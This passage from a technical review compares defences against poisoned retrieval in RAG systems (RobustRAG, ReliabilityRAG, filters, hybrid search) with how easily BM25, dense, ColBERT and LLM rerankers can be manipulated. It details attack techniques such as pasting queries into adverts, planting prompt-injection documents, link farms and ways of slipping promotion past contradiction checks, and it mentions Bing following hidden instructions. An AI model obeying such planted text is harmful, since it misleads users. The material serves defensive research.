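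With multiple-choice questions, the model answers once from each passage and the most common answer wins. If the leading answer among the honest passages is more than $k'$ votes ahead, $k'$ poisoned passages can't change the result. For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG counts keywords:

1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system discards answers of "I don't know".
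2. The system extracts keywords from the remaining answers, counting each keyword once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords that enough answers share. With ten short answers, two are enough.
4. The model writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages.

One poisoned passage adds at most one to any keyword's count. With ten short answers, a false keyword that appears in no clean passage's answer therefore never reaches the last step. The attacker can still push a keyword that appears in only one clean passage's answer over the threshold, so the certification procedure tries every combination of such keywords and certifies a question only if all the resulting final answers are correct.

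The table gives results for Llama 2 with ten passages. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which a language model graded from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed with one poisoned passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
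| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantees in the last column hold even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. Short answers lost little accuracy without an attack, but biographies got worse because keywords discard most of the text. A second version adds up the model's next-word probabilities across passages, which preserved more of the biographies' quality (70.6). Actual prompt injections and false passages succeeded at most 15% of the time.

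With five of the ten passages poisoned, the guarantee fell to zero. In PoisonedRAG's original test, planted texts usually filled all five places in the prompt, which would defeat any such vote. RobustRAG therefore needs a retriever that lets few poisoned passages through. The certification procedure also requires clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can use it to measure what share of a test set is safe, but not to check whether a live answer is safe.

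### Keeping the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loss from keywords by selecting whole documents. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The model then answers from the full text of that group.

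If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the method removes every malicious document as long as fewer than half of the documents are malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof covers cases where up to one fifth are malicious. The chance of keeping a malicious document then shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided the checker's errors are independent and rare enough. For small lists, Shen and colleagues rely on simulations, in which the method tolerated about three malicious documents out of 10 or seven out of 20.

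They compared the defences on GPT-4o-mini by putting a prompt injection in either the first or the last of ten documents.

| Defence | Natural Questions: clean / first / last (%) | Biographies: clean / first / last (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.6 / 31.2 / 41.0 | 81.0 / 65.6 / 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 / 57.6 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 60.4 / 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 / 59.6 / 65.4 | 80.1 / 77.9 / 79.0 |

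ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean documents, but its proof is weaker than RobustRAG's because an attacker can try to fool the contradiction checker. Shen and colleagues argue that a malicious document must disagree with the honest ones to change the answer, but that isn't always true of promotion. The rice-cooker shop could answer the question correctly and add that its own cooker reheats rice best, without contradicting any honest document. Such a document could pass the check against every honest answer at once, so the checker's errors wouldn't be independent. The main tests used standard prompt injections and false passages, not documents designed to avoid contradictions.

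For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples small groups of documents, choosing high-ranked ones more often, and looks for consistency among the groups' answers. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy on Natural Questions with up to 40% of 50 documents poisoned, but they poisoned the lowest-ranked ones. With the weights from their main setup, the bottom 20 documents account for only 3.7% of the draws, while the top document accounts for 10%. The defence therefore depends on keeping attackers out of the top ranks. A neural reranker set the order in these experiments, and attackers can fool such models by pasting the query into a document or inserting sentences.

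## Is neural search easier to manipulate than keyword and link-based search?

Neural search is easier to manipulate than keyword search by some measures and harder by others. These measures include how much skill or access an attacker needs, how many documents they must plant, how many queries the attack affects, how suspicious it looks, and whether the searcher ends up reading the attacker's message.

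### What BM25 rewards

Suppose the rice-cooker shop pastes the query "is cooked rice safe to reheat" in front of its ten-word advertisement. The table gives BM25 scores as a share of the highest score any passage could get for that query, with $k_1=0.9$, $b=0.4$ and an average passage length of 58 words. In any passage that contains the query's words, they all occur equally often, so the share doesn't depend on how rare each word is.

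| Passage | Length in words | Share of the maximum score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine answer, each query word once | 58 | 53% |
| Genuine answer, each query word twice | 58 | 69% |
| Advertisement alone | 10 | 0% |
| Query once, then advertisement | 16 | 61% |
| Query three times, then advertisement | 28 | 81% |
| Query ten times, then advertisement | 70 | 91% |
| Query 100 times, then advertisement | 610 | 96% |
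| List of 1,000 different words, including the query's | 1,000 | 13% |

The attacker needs only a good guess at what people will type. One copy of the query is enough for the advertisement to beat an average-length answer that uses each query word once, partly because the advertisement is so short. Each further copy adds less to the score and lengthens the passage, and the length penalty keeps the score from rising much above 96%.

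BM25's main protection is that a document sharing no word with the query scores zero, as the third row shows. An attacker who wants to appear for many queries must therefore include words from all of them. A 1,000-word list does this, but it loses most of its score because of its length. The attacker has better prospects on a narrow topic, where a list of 50 different words would score 54% for any query whose words it covers, about the same as an ordinary answer.

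The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimized against BM25 never succeeded, but each just repeated one word 50 times. With BM25's usual constants, that can't be the best possible passage. Replacing the 50th copy with another word from the same queries would lower the repeated word's weight by about 0.03% and add about half of the new word's. The optimization evidently stopped short of the best passage, so its failure doesn't show that BM25 is safe from broad attacks.

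BM25 also does little to stop sentence injection. If the shop adds its advertisement to a 58-word answer that uses each query word once, the score falls only from 53% to 51% of the maximum.

### What links add

Link-based ranking makes the attacker work outside the page. The best-known link score, PageRank, is

$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to p}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pages, the sum runs over the pages $u$ that link to $p$, $L(u)$ is the number of links on page $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. The average page scores about $1/N$.

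A new page that nobody links to scores $0.15/N$. If its one link points to the shop, it adds $0.85\times0.15/N$, or about $0.13/N$, to the shop's score. The shop would need eight such pages to gain as much as an average page's score. A single link from a page with 1,000 times the average score and 50 outgoing links would add $17/N$, about the same as 133 of these new pages.

Spammers build large groups of pages for this purpose, called link farms, and Parry and colleagues list them with hidden keywords among the common ways to raise a page's rank. Links therefore make an attack harder but don't prevent it. A page's PageRank is also the same for every query, so an engine has to combine it with a score for the text. Links don't help in a product catalogue or a company's internal files, where documents rarely link to one another. The attack studies covered so far mostly test systems that rank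 by text or images alone, so this comparison is based on the formula rather than on experiments.

### The same attack on BM25 and a dense retriever

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, ran the same simple attack on several kinds of retriever. For each query, they added five documents containing a copy of the query to the collection and measured how much that query's results worsened. In one version, the documents contained only the query. In the other, each also contained an instruction from a prompt-injection benchmark, which stands in for the attacker's message.

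The tests used 300 scientific claims from SciFact and 323 mostly short medical queries from NFCorpus. They compared BM25; BGE-small, a dense retriever with 33 million parameters; latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses word counts into vectors; and a hybrid of the BM25 and LSA rankings. The score columns give nDCG@10, and the last column covers the version with the added message.

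| Collection | Retriever | No attack | Query only | Query and message | Planted document in top ten (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 100 |
| SciFact | LSA | 0.295 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 100 |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 100 |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.269 | 0.271 | 100 |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.181 | 88 |
| NFCorpus | LSA | 0.221 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 82 |
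| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.160 | 91 |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.205 | 99 |

On SciFact, BM25 and BGE-small each lost just over 60% of their score, which is about the most that five documents can remove. If the only relevant document ranks first, placing five documents above it cuts nDCG@10 from 1 to 0.36. Because both retrievers lost about as much as they could, this result doesn't show which is easier to manipulate. On the hybrid, one copy was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact query, and the other four mainly pushed genuine results further down.

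The two retrievers differ a little more on NFCorpus. Documents containing only the query lowered BGE-small's score by 60% and BM25's by about 42%. When the documents also contained the attacker's message, both scores fell by about 41%. The second comparison matters more to most attackers, since a bare copy of the query promotes nothing. BGE-small's score probably fell less with the message because NFCorpus queries are short and the message outweighed them in the document's single vector, whereas BM25 only applied its mild length penalty.

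Both collections are tiny, with 5,183 and 3,633 documents, which favours the attacker. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a study of prompt injections built to be retrieved, found that success depends mainly on how closely the genuine documents match the query. Its attack never failed on NFCorpus, where the matches were weak. It sometimes failed on MS MARCO, and the genuine documents matched the query more closely when it failed than when it succeeded.

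### Knowing only part of the query

An attacker rarely knows a query word for word, so Sung and colleagues also tested the attack with only two or four randomly chosen query words, ignoring very short and very common ones. Against the hybrid on NFCorpus, knowing two words let the attacker get a planted document into the top ten for 85% of queries. But the average NFCorpus query has only 2.5 usable words, so two words usually reveal most of it.

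The 162 longest SciFact queries are a fairer test. Two words from a query (20% of the usable words) were enough for 39.5% of these queries, and four words (40%) were enough for 89.5%. Keyword matching is therefore vulnerable to attackers who can guess a few of the right words, at least when few other documents contain the same combination.

Sung and colleagues then tried to filter out documents that contained too many of the query's words, giving rare words more weight. The table shows the filter's downside for the hybrid, with SciFact first and NFCorpus second in each cell.

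| Filter | Full-query copies in top ten (%) | Four-word attack in top ten (%) | nDCG@10 without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 / 91 | 94 / 90 | 0.465 / 0.267 |
| Reject at 95% overlap | 0 / 0 | 78 / 22 | 0.440 / 0.134 |
| Reject at 40% overlap | – | 5 / 0.3 | 0.082 / 0.065 |

The lenient filter stopped every full copy on SciFact with little loss of search quality, but it halved search quality on NFCorpus. Relevant documents often contain every word of a two-word query, so the filter deleted them along with the copies. The strict filter stopped almost all the four-word attacks but left search nearly useless. Reranking for variety, which moves a document down if it resembles those above it, didn't keep the planted documents out of the top ten for any additional queries.

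### Mixing BM25 with embeddings

According to the 2026 survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, operators usually keep BM25 as a complement to dense retrieval. Combining the two might also make search harder to attack, because a passage optimized in embedding space often lacks the query's keywords. Zhong and colleagues found that 50 passages optimized for Contriever never succeeded against BM25.

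Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this idea on 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security specialists. The attacker plants two documents. One looks harmless and shares vocabulary with the other, which contains the malicious advice. Gradients guide the choice of words, and both documents have to reach the top five for the target query. The hybrid score is

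$$s(q,d)=\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

where $\hat v$ and $\hat b$ are the embedding and BM25 scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the query. Thornton counts an attack as a full success only if the documents also stay dormant, appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

| Attack optimizes | Embedding weight α | Both documents retrieved (%) | Retrieved and dormant (%) |
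| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding only | 1.0 (no BM25) | 38 | 6 |
| Embedding only | 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding and keywords | 0.7 | 100 | 20 |
| Embedding and keywords | 0.5 | 100 | 36 |
| Embedding and keywords | 0.3 | 100 | 44 |

Adding BM25 blocked all 50 attacks that ignored it. Thornton also concludes that the hybrid is much harder to attack even for someone who targets both scores, comparing success rates of 38% without BM25 and 20–44% with it. But the 38% measures retrieval alone, while the 20–44% also requires dormancy. When the same measure is used for both, the joint attack did better against the hybrid than the simpler attack did against embeddings alone, by either measure. This is partly because Thornton ran the joint attack on a smaller collection, a sample of 2,000 documents.

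Thornton recommends giving BM25 at least half of the weight. In these results, a 30% weight blocked the embedding-only attacks just as well, and the informed attacker succeeded least often at that setting. Giving BM25 more weight increases how much inserted keywords raise a document's score.

The hybrid also failed on a 2,000-article sample of Wikipedia, where both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 trials at every weight. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries, but an advertiser such as the rice-cooker shop wouldn't mind that.

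Query copying gets through a hybrid because it raises both scores at once. Sung and colleagues combined their rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

over the rankings $r$. A passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the BM25 list scores 1/61, or 0.016. A genuine document in 30th place on both lists scores 2/90, or 0.022, and beats it. A copy of the query that ranks first on both lists scores 0.033, the highest score possible.

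Some of Thornton's results seem to conflict with this, because simply inserting keywords failed in all 25 configurations. But those documents were over 300 tokens long, keywords made up at most 15% of them, and two documents had to reach the top five together. A short document that repeats the query can rank highly much more easily. Parry and colleagues found that putting a summary written by a language model at the start of a passage also tended to raise its rank at both stages, with BM25 and with cross-encoders.

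### Learned sparse and multi-vector retrievers

SPLADE, a learned sparse retriever, keeps some of BM25's word-by-word matching. It uses a language model to give each text a weight for every word in the vocabulary, with most weights set to zero. A document containing "automobile" can then match a query containing "car" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This removes BM25's main protection, since a document no longer needs to share a word with the query. An attacker could look for text that makes the model give weight to many words. Training penalizes this, but only on the training texts, so the limit might not hold for text written to defeat it.

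None of the attacks covered so far targeted SPLADE, so its real robustness is unclear. Tamber and Lin did not test SPLADE or BM25, but they expect that pasting the query or its keywords into a document would easily work on both.

There is more evidence on ColBERT, a multi-vector retriever that gives every token its own vector. It scores a document the way ColPali scores a page, by adding up the best match scores for each query token. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes this as a soft form of keyword matching. Zhong and colleagues attacked ColBERT on Natural Questions and measured how often a planted passage reached the top 20.

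| Passage length | One passage (%) | Ten passages (%) | 50 passages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens | 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| 250 tokens | 0.1 | 8.5 | 20.1 |

Against 50 short adversarial passages, ColBERT was more robust than the five single-vector retrievers in the same study. As with ColPali, a passage needs a good match for each query token to rank highly, much as a spam page needs each query word to rank highly under BM25. Longer adversarial passages were more effective because they have room for more matches.

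ColBERT has no counterpart to BM25's length penalty, though. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish version, points out that document tokens with no match in the query don't lower the score. The shop could therefore paste the query once and follow it with a long advertisement without lowering its score much, apart from any effect the surrounding text has on the token vectors. Repeating the query should gain it little, because the scoring counts only the best match for each query token (*Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, 2026). This would also explain why Parry and colleagues found ColBERT largely unaffected by words from monoT5's prompt.

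### Where each method is weaker

| | BM25 | Links | Dense retriever | LLM reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill and access | A guess at the query's words | Control of other pages, or links from them | None for pasted queries; the model's weights or API for optimized text | Text that influences the model |
| Documents needed | One per query or narrow topic | Many new pages or a few strong links | One per query; about ten for a topic | One, if it is already a candidate |
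| Queries covered | Those whose words the document contains | Any, if the text also matches | A topic, or many topics on a weak model | Any for which the document is a candidate |
| Visibility | Copied or repeated words | Invisible to readers; the operator can see the links | From gibberish to fluent text | From open commands to ordinary claims |
| Room for a message | Yes, at little cost | Yes, the page needn't change | Yes, but it makes the attack harder | Yes |

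BM25 is probably the easiest of these methods to fool for a single known query. By its formula, an average-length passage that starts with three copies of the query scores 75% of the maximum, more than a genuine answer that uses every query word twice. The dense retrievers Tamber and Lin tested usually did not rank a random passage first when the query was pasted into it.

BM25 resists attack better in some experiments, but in most of them the attackers weren't targeting it. *RAGuard* (2026), a study of layered defences for RAG, planted documents that a language model had rewritten to change their meaning. Attacks on dense retrievers without adversarial training succeeded 3% to 10% of the time on Natural Questions. Attacks on BM25 succeeded only once planted documents reached 30% of the collection, and then just 1% of the time. *RAGuard* warns against treating this as a defence, since the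 rewrites kept most of the original keywords and BM25 found few of the right documents in the first place.

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) used texts from a competition in which students rewrote their documents over eight rounds to rank higher for a set query. BM25's rankings changed the least of any model's from round to round, and BERT's changed more than ColBERT's. However, the students were optimizing for a different, undisclosed ranker. Assessors judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant, so a stable ranking may have failed to reflect real improvements.

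Added text can also lower a document's rank in keyword search. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, products that had ranked tenth stayed in the top ten after the attack 77.0% of the time with BM25 and 82.8% with the dense retriever. Without the instruction attack, the figures were 81% and 85%, so the difference between the retrievers is small.

Neural search is clearly weaker against attacks that have no good keyword counterpart. Ten optimized passages can appear for most searches on a topic, including searches the attacker has never seen. Hidden instructions can make an LLM reranker's results far worse than those of BM25 alone. A keyword engine doesn't follow instructions or read pixels, and it doesn't raise a document's score for words that only resemble the query's.

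### Manipulation of deployed search

Ben-Tov and Sharif list the search engines Elasticsearch and Meilisearch, Google's AI Overviews and the code editor Cursor among the products that use neural retrieval. They also link to two examples of the kind of text an attacker could control. One is a Reddit comment that jokingly recommends glue for pizza, which AI Overviews repeated as advice in 2024. The other is a 2023 post by the researcher Mark Riedl, who hid a message to Microsoft's Bing chatbot on his own web page and got the chatbot to follow it.

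In both cases, deployed systems relied on text they shouldn't have, but neither case was an attack on ranking. Nobody wrote the joke to rank well, and Riedl's page was a natural result for a search on his name. Nestaas and colleagues came closer to a real attack when their handwritten instructions changed the recommendations of live search products. Liu and colleagues describe MAWSEO, a method for criminal promotion that revises pages to raise their rank while evading vandalism detectors.

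Thornton's most realistic test used a copy of a security company's 156,777 public documents. Planted documents written for other collections failed in all three scenarios, but those optimized with the system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. The system searched by embeddings alone, and three scenarios is a very small sample.

Commercial web search engines rank pages on more than their text. Parry and colleagues note that search companies can fight spam by combining many features, and that relying on a single neural model would leave them with fewer ways to limit the effect of altered text. An adversarial page that scores higher on text might still rank below one with better links or a longer record, and laboratory tests don't show how often this happens. These tests are more informative about a chatbot that searches a company's files or a product catalogue, where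 the system may have only the text score to rank by.
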